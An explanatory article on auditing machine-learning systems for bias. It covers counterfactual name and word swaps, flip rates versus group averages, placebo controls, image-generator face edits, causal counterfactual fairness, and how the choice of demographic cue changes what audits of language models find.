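# Counterfactual testing and embedding analysis for detecting bias in datasets and learned representations

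## Why group averages can miss bias

Counterfactual testing and embedding analysis are two methods for finding bias in machine-learning systems and their training data. In a counterfactual test, an auditor changes one detail in an input, such as a loan application, that signals the applicant's sex, race or religion, and checks whether the system's decision changes. In embedding analysis, the auditor examines the lists of numbers that the system computes for names, sentences or photographs to see which groups and traits lie close together. Both methods exist because the more common check, comparing groups' average results, can show no difference even when individual decisions depend on a person's name.

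A *dataset* is a collection of records, such as ten thousand past loan applications with their outcomes. A *model* is a program that learns its behavior from a dataset instead of following rules that someone wrote. Training adjusts the model's internal numbers until its outputs fit the records reasonably well. A *protected attribute* is a trait, such as race or sex, that should not affect the decision under audit. A *proxy* is another feature that correlates with the protected attribute closely enough to stand in for it, as a postcode can for race. *Counterfactual Bias Testing for Application Tracking Systems* (Yashwant, Dubey and colleagues, 2026) recounts how an internal recruiting tool at Amazon learned to penalize résumés containing the word "women's", which acted as a proxy for sex.

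Models do arithmetic, so a model that reads résumés must first turn the text into numbers. The numbers it computes internally for an input are its *representation* of that input, and a vector (an ordered list) of them also goes by the name *embedding*. Real embeddings run to hundreds or thousands of entries. Auditors commonly measure how alike two of them are by *cosine similarity*, the cosine of the angle between the two vectors:

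cos(u, v) = (u · v) / (|u| |v|)

Here u · v is the sum of the products of matching entries, and |u| is the length of u. For example, suppose embeddings have only two entries, with a job advertisement at (4, 3) and a résumé at (3, 4). The products add up to 12 + 12 = 24 and each vector has length 5, so the similarity is 24/25, or 0.96. A résumé at (−3, 4) is at right angles to the advertisement and scores 0. Similarity ranges from 1 for vectors that point in the same direction to −1 for vectors that point in opposite directions. It doesn't depend on length, so a résumé at (6, 8) also scores 0.96.

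Software that matches candidates to jobs often ranks people by this score, and Yashwant and colleagues build their test system around it. Bias can enter through the score. If changing the name on the first résumé moved its embedding from (3, 4) to (5, 12), its score would fall to 0.86, and a résumé scoring 0.90 would overtake it even though neither candidate's qualifications had changed.

### Two senses of the word

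*Biases in the Blind Spot* (Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues, 2026) uses "bias" descriptively, to mean a systematic shift in decisions caused by the presence or absence of some attribute. It distinguishes this from the normative sense, in which bias means unfairness or discrimination.

In one example, Claude Sonnet 4, a language model made by Anthropic, received two loan applications with identical finances that differed only in a single sentence about religious affiliation. It approved one and rejected the other. Across 2,500 applications, it approved members of minority religions 3.7 percentage points more often. This is a bias in the descriptive sense, whether or not anyone considers it unfair, and a bank would have a hard time defending it.

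Other shifts are less clear-cut. In the same study, the model QwQ-32B screened job candidates and accepted résumés about four percentage points more often when they showed stronger Spanish. An employer might want that for a bilingual job, but would want to know the reason for it if the job didn't involve Spanish. Since the test result is the same in both cases, deciding whether the shift is unfair requires considering what the job involves.

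### The usual statistics

A *summary statistic* is one number that describes a whole group or dataset. The simplest in this field is the approval rate, or selection rate, which is the number of people a model approves divided by the number who applied. An auditor can compare two groups by subtracting or dividing their rates. If a lender approves 50 of 100 men and 35 of 100 women, the difference is 15 percentage points and the ratio is 35% / 50%, or 0.70.

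How serious a disparity between two groups appears can depend on whether it is measured as a difference or a ratio. Approval rates of 95% and 80% are 15 points apart, and their ratio is 0.84. Rates of 5% and 3.5% are only 1.5 points apart, but their ratio is 0.70, which is a larger relative gap.

US employment law uses this ratio in the *four-fifths rule*, under which a selection rate below 80% of the most-selected group's rate counts as a warning sign that a hiring procedure disadvantages one group. The lender's 0.70 would fail this check and 0.84 would pass. Several federal agencies set out the rule in 1978 in their Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures. It is used in claims of *disparate impact*, which the law firm Ogletree Deakins explains as harm to a protected group from a practice that looks neutral. Such harm can be unlawful without proof of intent. *Disparate treatment*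 occurs when an employer intentionally treats a person less favorably because of a protected characteristic.

The rule's official standing has since weakened. In December 2026 the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), the federal agency that enforces the law against job discrimination, approved a final rule rescinding its guidelines on selection procedures and adverse impact, according to SHRM's *EEOC Rescinds Longstanding Employee Selection Guidelines* (2026). Employers can still face claims from private plaintiffs and state regulators because disparate impact is part of the Civil Rights Act itself, as National Law Review's *The EEOC's Regulatory Agenda* (2026) explained before the vote. But they lose an accepted method for showing that a challenged procedure is job-related. The EEOC had also stated that its action would not affect how other agencies apply the guidelines. Auditors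 still use 80% as a convenient benchmark, and Yashwant and colleagues calibrate their pass and fail thresholds against it.

Error rates by group, unlike selection rates, take into account whether the decisions were right. For a lender, the false-negative rate is the share refused among people who would have repaid, and the false-positive rate is the share approved among people who would have defaulted. Yashwant and colleagues trace two standard criteria to 2016 work by Hardt and others. *Equalized odds* requires both error rates to match across groups, while *equal opportunity* requires only the false-negative rates to match. These rates are hard to measure in practice because a lender rarely learns whether the people it refused would have repaid.

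### One hundred applications, two names

Suppose an auditor submits each of 100 loan applications to a model twice, changing only the name so that it suggests a different group. The name is the *cue*, replacing it is a *swap*, and the two versions of an application form a *matched pair*. In this invented example, the model makes the following decisions.

| | Approved under the second name | Refused under the second name |
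|---|---|---|
| **Approved under the first name** | 60 | 10 |
| **Refused under the first name** | 10 | 20 |

The model approves 70 of the 100 applications under each name, so the difference in approval rates is zero and their ratio is 1. But it approves only 60 of the applications under both names. It approves another 10 only under the first name and a different 10 only under the second, so changing the name changes the decision on 20 applications, a *flip rate* of 20%.

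A little algebra shows why the averages miss this. Write b for the number of applications that succeed only under the first name, c for the number that succeed only under the second, and n for the total. Then:

difference in approval rates = (b − c) / n

flip rate = (b + c) / n

The difference between the two approval rates depends only on the net number of flips, so ten flips from approval to rejection cancel ten from rejection to approval. Two approval rates of 70% can occur with anywhere from 0 to 60 changed decisions per 100 (up to 30 in each direction).

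Opposite effects like these can follow a pattern. For example, the model might favor the first name on business loans and the second on car loans. Separate averages for each type of loan would then show two large gaps, but an auditor would have to think of splitting the applications that way.

Testing in pairs can still miss bias if an auditor adds up the pairs in a way that lets opposite effects cancel. Arcuschin and colleagues count the flips in each direction and flag an attribute only when the two counts differ by more than chance would explain. Ten flips in each direction would raise no flag. That suits their purpose, which is to find consistent preferences, but it can miss cases where an applicant's name decided whether they got a loan.

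Yashwant and colleagues found a milder disagreement between measures in a demonstration with 100 invented candidates, five job openings and nine demographic variants of each résumé. For every variant, shifts in score and the share of candidates who stayed on the shortlist were within tolerance. But the average number of places candidates moved, up or down, gave borderline results, as did a measure of ranking quality. One of the borderline results came from the neutral baseline, which had no demographic cue, so the demonstration is weak evidence of bias and better evidence that the choice of statistic can determine what an audit finds.

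Some of the 20 flips in the table may have nothing to do with names. Language models usually choose their words partly at random, so the same application, sent twice under the same name, can get two different answers. The share of repeated runs that disagree is the *instability floor*. Until someone measures it, nobody can tell how many of the 20 flips changing the name caused.

### Real differences and missing labels

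Comparing group averages can also flag a model that makes no errors. Suppose 100 people from each of two groups, A and B, apply for a loan, and 80 from group A and 60 from group B would repay it. A model that predicts repayment perfectly approves exactly those people. Its approval rates are 80% and 60%, a ratio of 0.75, so it fails the four-fifths rule, which requires a ratio of at least 0.8.

Now suppose a cruder model approves 70 people from each group. The ratio of approval rates is 1, which looks ideal, but the model reaches it by refusing 10 people in group A who would have repaid, one in eight of the creditworthy applicants there, and approving 10 in group B who will default.

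So comparing error rates works better in this case, provided that it is fair to take the difference in repayment into account. It may not be fair if people in group B default more often because earlier lenders charged them higher interest. A model that predicts default accurately would then perpetuate the effects of that earlier treatment.

How much an unequal average proves is also politically disputed. In December 2026 the EEOC voted to stop requiring larger employers to report the race and sex of their staff each year. *US civil rights agency drops 60-year-old requirement for companies* (WGAU, 2026) reports that the agency's chair, Andrea Lucas, argued that such reports encourage people to assume that any disparity results from discrimination. The dissenting commissioner, Kalpana Kotagal, cited a lawsuit alleging that a waste company, Allied Services, routinely rejected qualified women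 as truck drivers. The reports in that case showed one woman among roughly 50 employees over four years. Such a large imbalance is an excellent reason to investigate, but it doesn't establish what happened to any particular applicant, and a smaller imbalance would establish much less.

Deleting the protected attribute from the records may make little difference to a model, which can often infer it from other columns. It also makes the auditor's job harder, because group rates can't be computed without the label. Suppose two groups are equal in size, and that postcode, school and first language each predict the right group for 80% of people. Any one of them gives odds of 4 to 1. If all three agree, and if they are independent of one another within each group, the odds multiply to 64 to 1, which is better than 98% certainty. Real columns carry overlapping information, so the gain is usually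 smaller, but a model with dozens of columns can combine many of them.

A person's group can be recoverable even when no single column gives any hint of it. Suppose half the people in group A rent their homes and are paid weekly, while the other half own their homes and are paid monthly. In group B, half rent and are paid monthly, and half own and are paid weekly. Each column has the same average in both groups, because half of each group rents and half of each group is paid weekly. But the two columns together identify every person's group.

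### Two questions for an auditor

Counterfactual testing checks whether the output changes when the cue changes. Since before language models existed, labor economists have sent employers matched applications that differ only in a signal such as the name. Yashwant and colleagues cite the best-known of these experiments, from 2004, in which résumés with distinctively White-sounding names drew substantially more callbacks than otherwise identical ones with distinctively Black-sounding names. Both versions of an application have the same income and debts, so real differences between groups don't affect the comparison. The auditor also has a result for every pair and can count opposite effects separately. However, the auditor has to know which cue to change. A model that picks up the group from a combination of postcode and school may not react to a new name at all.

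Embedding analysis examines what a representation contains. An auditor can measure whether the embeddings of one group's names lie closer to certain words, such as those for careers, than the embeddings of another group's names do. An auditor can also train a *probe*, a small classifier that tries to predict the group from the model's internal numbers. If the probe succeeds on records with no group label, the representation still contains the information that was deleted from the records. The model's decisions may not depend on that information, because a model can compute something without using it.

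## How altered inputs are made

A fair comparison can take a lot of work. For *Are Emily and Greg More Employable Than Lakisha and Jamal?* (2004), Bertrand and Mullainathan answered more than 1,300 newspaper job advertisements in Boston and Chicago with nearly 5,000 invented résumés bearing White- or Black-sounding names. They then counted how many drew a call or e-mail about an interview.

Bertrand and Mullainathan began with real résumés from job-search websites and removed the names and contact details. They adapted Boston résumés for Chicago employers, and Chicago résumés for Boston employers, by substituting local schools and firms. They sorted the résumés into higher and lower quality and usually sent each employer two of each. Within each pair, they randomly gave one résumé a White-sounding name, such as Emily Walsh, and the other a Black-sounding name, such as Lakisha Washington.

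To find names that signal race, the researchers searched Massachusetts birth certificates from 1974 to 1979 for names much more common in one racial group than in the other. They then asked people in public places in Chicago, 30 for each name, which race they would guess. Maurice and Jerome are distinctively Black names in the birth records, but they failed this check because many respondents didn't perceive them that way. The researchers also considered signaling race through membership of a minority organization, but decided against it because membership might convey more than race.

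Résumés with White-sounding names received callbacks 9.65% of the time, compared with 6.45% for those with Black-sounding names, a ratio of 1.5. Each group had 2,435 résumés. Employers favored applicants with White-sounding names for 111 advertisements and applicants with Black-sounding names for 46. For most of the other advertisements, employers called no applicants.

Earlier studies sent pairs of actors to job interviews. The actors knew the purpose of the study, and any two people differ in many ways even after careful training. Résumés avoid both problems. But no employer received the same résumé under two names, so the four applicants at each firm also had different work histories. Random assignment balanced those histories across the names only on average. In each group, 72% had a college degree, and average experience was 7.86 years in one group and 7.83 in the other. The overall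 gap can therefore be attributed to the names, but any single employer's choice could still reflect differences in work history. A software auditor can remove those differences by submitting the same document twice under different names, provided the system retains nothing from the first submission.

### Ways of altering a text

The simplest method is to replace words from a list. Garg, Perot and colleagues (2018), in *Counterfactual Fairness in Text Classification through Robustness*, used it on toxicity classifiers, which estimate how likely it is that an online comment is rude enough to drive people out of a discussion. From a list of 50 identity terms, their program takes two, such as "gay" and "straight", and exchanges them wherever they occur. An ordinary classifier gave "Some people are gay" a 98% chance of being toxic and "Some people are straight" a 2% chance. To summarize such differences,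 they average over all the swapped versions x′ of a comment x:

gap(x) = average of |f(x) − f(x′)|

where f is the classifier's estimate, from 0 to 1. The sentence about gay people has a gap of 0.96 if "straight" is the only replacement.

Substitution takes little work, but the program swaps words without regard to context. It would turn "Christians go to church" into "Jews go to church", and it would treat the "straight" in "go straight home" as an identity term. Garg and colleagues measured the gap only on comments of at most ten tokens (roughly, words), where a swap is more likely to make sense. Substitution also misses any term that isn't on the list. When the researchers trained a classifier with one placeholder in place of every listed term, the gap fell to zero for those terms, but for terms they had kept off the list it was 0.090, practically the same as the ordinary classifier's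 0.091.

A template is a sentence with empty slots, such as "NAME is a ADJECTIVE", that can be filled with different words to make grammatical sentences that are otherwise identical. *Exposing the Unsaid* (Pelossi, Sevastjanova and colleagues, 2026) starts from "She decided to work as", replaces "She" with names such as Luca or Eren, and compares how a model continues each sentence. The word lists come from ConceptNet, a database of related concepts, or from a helper language model. A person can edit each list before use, since the helper model's biases could affect which words it proposes. The paper also cites evidence that short fixed templates reveal more about a model's grammatical habits than about its associations with the words in the slot. This criticism still partly applies to the paper's tool, which varies the words more than the sentence structure.

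Auditors can also put names into whole documents. *AgentFairBench* (Morla, Bellibatlu and colleagues, 2026) uses profiles of job applicants, borrowers and patients with no demographic details. Each profile appears under six names, covering White, Black and Hispanic men and women. Writing the profiles from scratch means that only the name has to change. A real document, such as a letter, is more convincing, but the auditor has to search it for other clues to the person's group.

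Finally, a language model can rewrite the document, adjusting pronouns and adding details that a name doesn't convey, such as a disability. It may also make changes that nobody asked for.

### A pipeline that writes its own résumés

Yashwant and colleagues use language models for nearly every step of their audit of applicant-ranking software. In the first phase, a model writes base résumés for a job, leaving out name, age, photograph, nationality, religion and disability. The model deliberately makes some of the candidates unqualified so that the audit can detect cues that raise the ranking of people who shouldn't be shortlisted. An audit of qualified candidates alone would miss this effect.

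In the second phase, the model writes nine variants of each base résumé, under instructions to keep the skills and experience and add only certain personal details. Six base résumés and their variants make 60 documents. The details fall on five axes: sex (combined with whether the name is French or North African), age, commuting distance, languages and disability.

The paper describes each variant as changing one axis at a time, but in its table all nine variants change at least two, and five change four. The largest average shift in score came from a variant describing an older woman with a disability, and that comparison can't show which of the three details caused it. Only one pair of variants isolates an axis. Both describe a young man with a French name, a disability and some English, but one lives close to the job and the other far away. Their scores rose above the base by an average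 of 0.0013 and 0.0025, respectively, so the longer commute raised the score by about 0.001, although one would expect it to lower the score. Bertrand and Mullainathan avoided this difficulty by varying name and résumé quality independently, so they could see that higher quality raised callbacks from 8.5% to 10.8% for White-sounding names but only from 6.2% to 6.7% for Black-sounding ones.

Language is also an awkward attribute to vary because English may be a real qualification for the job, in which case a higher score for it isn't a fault.

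The baseline is also unclear, because the base résumés are supposed to contain no personal details, yet the table assigns them to a young man with a French name who lives nearby. If the résumés describe such a man, they aren't neutral, and if they don't, each comparison mixes the effect of belonging to a group with the effect of mentioning personal details at all.

To rank the candidates, another language model extracts a standard text from each résumé, with fields for role, skills, speciality, expertise, education and domains. An embedding model then scores this text against the job description by cosine similarity. No field is clearly meant for a name or an address, so the extraction may remove some cues before the embedding model receives them. That would reduce the risk of bias from those cues in a product that works the same way, but it would leave the embedding model itself largely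 untested.

The pipeline then ranks each variant separately. Candidates with the North African woman's details, for example, are ranked only against each other. Suppose three candidates score 0.90, 0.88 and 0.86, and a cue lowers each score by 0.05. They now score 0.85, 0.83 and 0.81, in the same order, so every measure based on rank shows no effect. In a real pool where only the best candidate had the cue, that person would drop from first place to last. Comparing scores would reveal the penalty. In this demonstration the average score shifts were all below 0.01, so separate ranking did not hide a large uniform penalty, but it could in another system.

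Yashwant and colleagues recognize that the model might weaken a résumé while rewriting it, and they propose a check. For a variant V of a base résumé B, they compute

drift = |s(V, job) − s(B, job)|

where s is the similarity score that the ranking uses. But this is the audit's own measure of bias with the sign removed. A ranker that penalizes women and a writer that makes women's résumés worse would both produce a large drift. Telling them apart takes evidence from outside the ranker, for example from people who compare the skills in the two versions without knowing which is the original. The team did compare a sample with real résumés for the same role, though it describes the result as directional rather than a rigorous validation.

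### One loan letter, four swaps

Edits to an input can go wrong. For example, an auditor might want to change only the applicant's sex in a hypothetical letter supporting a loan.

| Version | Text |
|---|---|
| Original | Karen Miller has run a bakery for six years. She earns $41,000 a year and has never missed a payment. She is treasurer of the women's running club. |
| Sound swap | Kevin Miller has run a bakery for six years. He earns $41,000 a year and has never missed a payment. He is treasurer of the men's running club. |
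| Pronoun left unchanged | Kevin Miller has run a bakery for six years. She earns $41,000 a year and has never missed a payment. He is treasurer of the men's running club. |
| Club left unchanged | Kevin Miller has run a bakery for six years. He earns $41,000 a year and has never missed a payment. He is treasurer of the women's running club. |
| Tone changed | Kevin Miller has built a thriving bakery over six years of hard work. He earns $41,000 a year and has never once missed a payment. He is treasurer of the men's running club. |

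The valid swap changes the first name, two pronouns and the word describing the club, and keeps everything relevant to repayment the same. A safer version would delete "women's" from the original and "men's" from the swap, in case mentioning a men's club affects the model's output.

The stray "She" makes it unclear whose income the letter reports, and a careful lender might well query it. If the model refuses Kevin for this reason, the audit will record a bias against men. Repeating the test on a thousand letters won't help, because the error is always in the swapped version and so skews the result in the same direction each time.

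Leaving the women's club in the altered letter usually hides a bias. Suppose the model ignores first names and pronouns but marks down any letter containing "women's", as Amazon's recruiting tool did with résumés. It would mark down the original and altered letters equally and appear fair.

In the last version the facts are the same, but the letter is five words longer and much more flattering. A model that approves it more readily may just be responding to the confident prose. This is the fault to expect when a language model does the rewriting, and it is the hardest to spot because the letter reads well. A program can list every word that differs between the two versions, so that a person only has to judge whether each difference belongs there.

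### Controls

Even a sound swap doesn't show which group the model treats unusually. Suppose it approves 60% of loan letters with the name Karen and 70% of the same letters with the name Kevin. An *unmarked version*, which refers only to "the applicant", can help show which rate is unusual. If the model approves 70% of these too, it is probably penalizing women. If it approves 60%, it is probably favoring men. The comparison is imperfect because loan letters usually include a name, and the model might treat one without a name as incomplete.

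A *placebo swap* changes a detail that shouldn't matter and doesn't signal a group, such as changing a running club to a walking club. Auditors use it because some models are sensitive to almost any edit. Suppose that among 100 letters, 4 decisions change when the auditor resubmits the same text, 9 change after the placebo swap and 11 change after the name swap. Compared with the instability floor of 4, the name appears to matter a good deal, but after allowing for the placebo's effect, it accounts for perhaps 2 decisions, which could easily be chance.

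The placebo should resemble the real edit. Morla and colleagues tested whether asking a model to reason before deciding changes how it treats different groups. Because this request makes the prompt longer, they added a control prompt with an instruction of the same length that didn't ask for reasoning. If the control produces the same change, reasoning isn't the cause. An auditor who suspects that longer letters do better can likewise pad the original. Morla and colleagues also planted a large disparity in the scores and confirmed that their test recovered it. Without this check, a finding of no bias might only mean that the test doesn't work.

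Auditors also need several names per group. "Karen" is slang for a demanding middle-aged White woman, so the result of the loan test might have more to do with that stereotype than with the applicant's sex. With ten women's names and ten men's names, the auditor can see whether the difference between the groups is larger than the differences within them. Replacing Karen with Susan is a good placebo because it shows how much the result changes when the name changes but the sex doesn't. Using more names doesn't remove associations that all the names in a group share, such as with a social class.

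### Swaps that are not symmetric

Unlike the pairs discussed so far, some pairs have a different right answer for each sentence. Garg and colleagues call these *asymmetric counterfactuals* and give the example of "That's so gay" and "That's so straight". People often use "gay" as an insult in internet forums and rarely use "straight" that way, so a good classifier should score the two sentences differently.

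The researchers expected that replacing the group named in a comment would change whether the comment was toxic more often when the original was toxic. A comment may be toxic only because it attaches a stereotype to a particular group, so replacing the group removes the insult. A harmless comment usually stays harmless whichever group it mentions. The ordinary classifier's scores changed by an average of 0.241 on toxic comments and 0.140 on non-toxic ones after the replacement. Some of the change on toxic comments may be correct, so the researchers concentrated on the non-toxic ones. Even there, a replacement can change whether a comment is toxic, as when a harmless comment about "black power" becomes a toxic one about "white power".

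Their attempt to remove the gap shows what happens when asymmetry goes unnoticed. They trained a classifier with a penalty for scoring the two versions of a comment differently:

total loss = ordinary loss + λ × average of |g(x) − g(x′)|

Here g is the model's raw score before conversion to a probability, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. With λ at 5, the gap on non-toxic comments fell from 0.140 to 0.002, and overall accuracy barely changed. But the gap on toxic comments fell to 0.004, so the classifier now gave asymmetric pairs nearly equal scores too. Among test comments with identity terms, it missed 83 toxic ones that the ordinary classifier had caught. One researcher judged that 27 of these had an asymmetric counterpart. The penalized classifier also caught 20 toxic comments that the ordinary one had missed, none of which had an asymmetric counterpart.

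The embeddings suggest that this happened because the model had almost stopped distinguishing identity terms from each other. The average cosine similarity between the terms rose from 0.25 to 0.87. Applying the penalty only to non-toxic comments gave a similar result (0.81), because both kinds of comment use the same word embeddings.

When testing an existing model, it is a mistake to count every difference between its answers to the original and altered inputs as bias. An auditor can exclude pairs that plainly deserve different answers, but someone has to decide which pairs those are, preferably before seeing the results.

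### Moving a face through an image generator

Photographs are harder to edit than letters because you can't change a face's sex or skin color by replacing a single word. Balakrishnan, Xiong and colleagues (2020) solved this in *Towards causal benchmarking of bias in face analysis algorithms* by using StyleGAN2, a program that turns a vector of numbers into a realistic picture of a person who doesn't exist. Small changes to the vector produce small changes to the face, so the task is to find which direction in the space of vectors corresponds to which trait.

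They generated 5,000 faces and paid people to rate each one for sex, skin color, hair length, age and several other traits. For each trait they fitted a linear model that predicts the rating from the vector. This gives a direction n along which the predicted rating rises fastest. Starting from a vector z, they could then produce a series of faces from

z + c·v

where v is the direction of movement and c is how far to go.

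Using n itself as v can change other traits too, because the directions for different traits overlap. When the researchers shortened hair this way, the faces also became more masculine. They corrected for this by removing the overlap. For example, suppose the vectors have only two entries, the direction for longer hair is (4, 3), and the direction for a more feminine face is (0, 1). Adding (4, 3) raises the predicted femininity by 3, since (4, 3) · (0, 1) = 3. Subtracting 3 × (0, 1) from (4, 3) leaves (4, 0), and a step in that direction lengthens the hair without changing the predicted femininity.

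The team produced 1,000 sets of eight faces, covering each combination of two sexes, two skin tones and two hair lengths. They used these to test two of their own classifiers, which predict a person's sex from a photograph. On real photographs of members of parliament, both classifiers made far more errors on dark-skinned women than on any other group. On the matched faces, skin tone had a negligible effect, while hair length, age, facial hair and sex all mattered. Almost none of the light-skinned women in the real photographs had short hair, so an effect of hair length could be mistaken for an effect of skin tone.

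The classifiers did fail more often on those dark-skinned women, but this result suggests addressing the disparity differently, by training on more short-haired women and long-haired men of every race. The result also depends on which faces the generator can produce. StyleGAN2 tends to produce faces that look White, and changing the skin tone of such a face is a narrower test than changing the person's apparent race.

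Removing the overlap between directions didn't prevent every unintended change. Lengthening a man's hair often gave him a beard as well, and turning a dark-skinned man into a woman tended to add earrings. The paper gives no rate for either. The team noticed the earrings only after the ratings were complete, so it couldn't adjust for them in its analysis. Sometimes the main edit failed too, and raters saw a man where the generator was supposed to produce a woman.

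For this reason, Balakrishnan and colleagues labeled each image by what people saw in it rather than by what the generator was meant to produce. Five people rated each image on each trait. The team then discarded faces that looked fake or that raters couldn't clearly classify, which removed 2,287 of the 8,000 images, or 29%. The ratings also let the team adjust statistically for traits such as beards. An automatic classifier would have been cheaper, but any bias in it would have affected the test. The roughly 520,000 human ratings cost 1.2 cents each, or only about $6,000 in total.

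Tests of face recognition, which decides whether two photographs show the same person, need one more check because editing someone's age or expression may make them look like someone else. *Benchmarking Algorithmic Bias in Face Recognition* (2023) therefore uses the consensus of human raters to judge identity as well. Its test set has 12,000 pairs of images showing the same face and 36,000 showing different faces.

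### Keeping the person and changing the setting

Newer image sets mostly use diffusion models, which build a picture by gradually removing noise and can follow written instructions. Many of these sets keep the background and change the person's race, sex or age. *Cultural counterfactuals*, a set of 59,827 images from Thoughtworks, keeps the person and changes the setting. One group of images varies the setting across six religions, another across eight countries and a third across homes at three income levels.

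The people are synthetic, but the settings are real photographs. Using real settings seems wise because *Exposing Blindspots*, which evaluated image generators across six countries, found that the generators often misrepresent culture. An image editor combines the two pictures, and automatic filters check the result. One filter uses CLIP, a model that computes embeddings of images, to compare the result with both originals, and rejects it if the similarity is below 0.85 for the person or 0.75 for the setting. Another program cuts the person out, and the vision-language model Qwen2.5-VL must then recognize the religion, country or income level from what remains.

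Thoughtworks retries rejected images up to 25 times in each of five rounds, sometimes with a new background. It reports that this preserved over 98% of the data, but that figure includes all the retries, so a single edit could fail much more often. The filters may also introduce bias. Requiring Qwen2.5-VL to recognize every setting favors obvious, perhaps stereotyped, scenes, and a smaller Qwen2.5-VL is one of the models Thoughtworks later tests with the images. The CLIP comparison covers the whole picture, so it could miss a small change to a person's expression or clothing.

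People reviewed random samples of 100 images by hand. A sample of this size is enough to catch a common fault but not a rare one. If 3% of the images were faulty, a sample of 100 would contain no faulty ones about 5% of the time (0.97 to the power of 100).

Changing the setting raises the problem of asymmetry again. Thoughtworks asked models to suggest a salary and a rent for the person in the picture. A lower salary for someone standing near a mosque is hard to justify, but the building has some relevance to rent. *When Tom Eats Kimchi* (Kim, Thu and colleagues, 2025) uses a task with less room for argument, in which models identify a food that stays the same while the person eating it changes. The correct answer doesn't depend on who is eating, so any change in the answer is an error. The models relied too heavily on the person's appearance and misidentified the dish.

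## What a changed name or word stands for

Replacing "Karen" with "Kevin" in a loan letter shows how a model responds to a name, but not what would have happened if Karen Miller had been born a man. The altered letter keeps her bakery, income and payment record, though as a man she might have gone to a different school, earned more and never opened a bakery.

Kusner, Loftus and colleagues (2017), in *Counterfactual Fairness*, give the question about Karen's other life a precise form. They call a model *counterfactually fair* if its decision about a person would be the same had that person belonged to a different group:

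P(Ŷ_{A←a}(U) = y | X = x, A = a) = P(Ŷ_{A←a′}(U) = y | X = x, A = a)

Here Ŷ is the model's decision, A is the protected attribute, X is everything else on record about the person, and U is the unobserved background factors. A←a′ means "set A to a′ and let everything that depends on A change accordingly". Both sides of the equation describe the same real person, with record x and attribute a. The equation must hold for every decision y and every other value a′ that the attribute could take.

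### Letting the consequences follow

To work out the consequences, one needs a *causal graph*, a diagram with an arrow from each cause to its effects. A small one might have three arrows:

group → schooling

background → schooling

schooling → decision

Suppose schools in minority neighborhoods are worse, which costs each minority pupil two years of education:

schooling = 14 + U − 2A

A is 1 for the minority and 0 for the majority, and U is the effect, in years, of a person's background. An employer's model shortlists anyone with at least 13 years of schooling, so it rejects a minority applicant who has 12. Kusner and colleagues would test this decision in three steps.

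1. *Abduction*: infer the background factors from the record. Since 12 = 14 + U − 2, this applicant's U is 0.
2. *Action*: change the attribute, setting A to 0.
3. *Prediction*: recompute everything that depends on the attribute. Schooling is now 14 + 0 − 0, or 14 years.

With 14 years of schooling she would make the shortlist, so the model isn't counterfactually fair. Real records rarely determine U exactly, so the first step usually gives a range of possible values with probabilities.

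This model would get a perfect score on a swap audit. It never receives the applicant's group, so changing her name can't affect the result. A second model adds two years to the schooling of minority applicants before applying the same cutoff.

| | Actual decision | Group label changed, schooling held at 12 | Group changed, schooling recomputed |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Model using schooling only** | Reject | Reject | Shortlist |
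| **Model adding two years for minority applicants** | Shortlist | Reject | Shortlist |

The second model fails the swap test and passes the test of counterfactual fairness, so the two tests disagree about both models.

An example from Kusner and colleagues shows why someone might want a model to use the protected attribute. Aggressive drivers have more accidents and prefer red cars. Members of a certain race also prefer red cars, but they are no more aggressive and have no more accidents. An insurer that charges more for red cars therefore overcharges members of that race. If the insurer adds race to a linear model, the model can subtract the part of the color preference that comes from race, leaving a better guide to aggression.

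But somebody has to supply the causal equations, and data can't fully check them. Suppose half of the majority have 13 years of schooling and half have 15, while half of the minority have 11 and half have 13. Perhaps everyone in the minority would have had two more years if they had grown up in the majority, or perhaps those with 11 would have had 15 and those with 13 would have had the same. Both accounts predict the same records, and we can't observe which is right because nobody grows up in both groups. Kusner and colleagues acknowledge that such assumptions are generally unfalsifiable, even with experimental data.

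The researchers tried the method on records of 21,790 US law students. They assumed that an unobserved quantity, knowledge, affects entrance-exam scores, college grades and first-year law grades, and that race and sex also affect all three. When they generated records for the same students with a different race, an ordinary model's predictions of first-year grades changed, and so did those of a model that never received race or sex, though by less. Predicting from estimated knowledge alone meets the fairness definition but is somewhat less accurate, with a typical error of 0.929 instead of 0.873. The researchers used their assumed causal model to make the comparison, so the results can't confirm that the causal model is right.

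A swap doesn't require such a theory of society, because it measures a narrower quantity that causal theorists call a *direct effect*. *What's Sex Got to Do With Fair Machine Learning?* (Hu and Kohler-Hausmann, 2020) discusses the standard example, graduate admissions at Berkeley in the 1970s. Berkeley accepted 44% of the men who applied and 35% of the women. The gap vanished within departments, and arose overall because women applied more often to departments that rejected most applicants. The direct effect of sex is the effect that remains when the department stays the same, and the indirect effect is the effect that sex has through the choice of department. Changing the name on an application would not change the department, so it could detect only the direct effect.

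### Four ways to signal the same group

An auditor has to choose a cue to stand for the group, even to measure a direct effect. In *Different Demographic Cues Yield Inconsistent Conclusions About LLM Personalization and Bias*, Tonneau, Sehgal and colleagues (2026) tested whether the choice matters. They sent 14.8 million prompts to three language models: LLaMA-3.1 8B, OLMo2-7B and GPT-5.2. In each prompt, a user asked whether to see a doctor, what starting salary to request, or whether someone such as an employer was breaking the law. The right answer never depended on the user's race or sex, and the models had to reply with "yes", "no" or a number.

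The team wrote 14,440 base prompts and signaled the user's group in four ways:

- a first name, such as Tyrone, in a line above the question that imitates a chatbot's stored memory of the user
- an explicit label in the same kind of line, such as "a Black male"
- an earlier conversation between a chatbot and a real Black or White American
- dialect, by rewriting the question in African American Vernacular English, so that "I have had" might become "I done had"

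The names came from three published lists and the conversations from two datasets. Another language model did the dialect translations. A native speaker then checked all 546 phrases that make up the prompts and corrected two.

For each prompt, the researchers subtracted the model's answer without a cue from its average answer with one. They then correlated the shifts from two different cues across prompts. A correlation of 1 means the shifts rise and fall together perfectly, and 0 means they have no linear relationship.

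| Comparison | Average correlation |
|---|---|
| Same group, names from different lists | 0.99 |
| Same group, conversations from different datasets | 0.92 |
| Same group, names and labels | 0.84 |
| Same group, conversations and other cues | 0.7 |
| Same group, dialect and other cues | 0.49 |
| Black and White names, or Black and White users' conversations | 0.99 |
| Black and White labels | 0.89 |

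Overall, different cues for the same group correlated at about 0.66, while the Black and White versions of the same cue correlated at about 0.98. Tonneau and colleagues conclude that how a prompt signals identity affects the models more than which group it signals.

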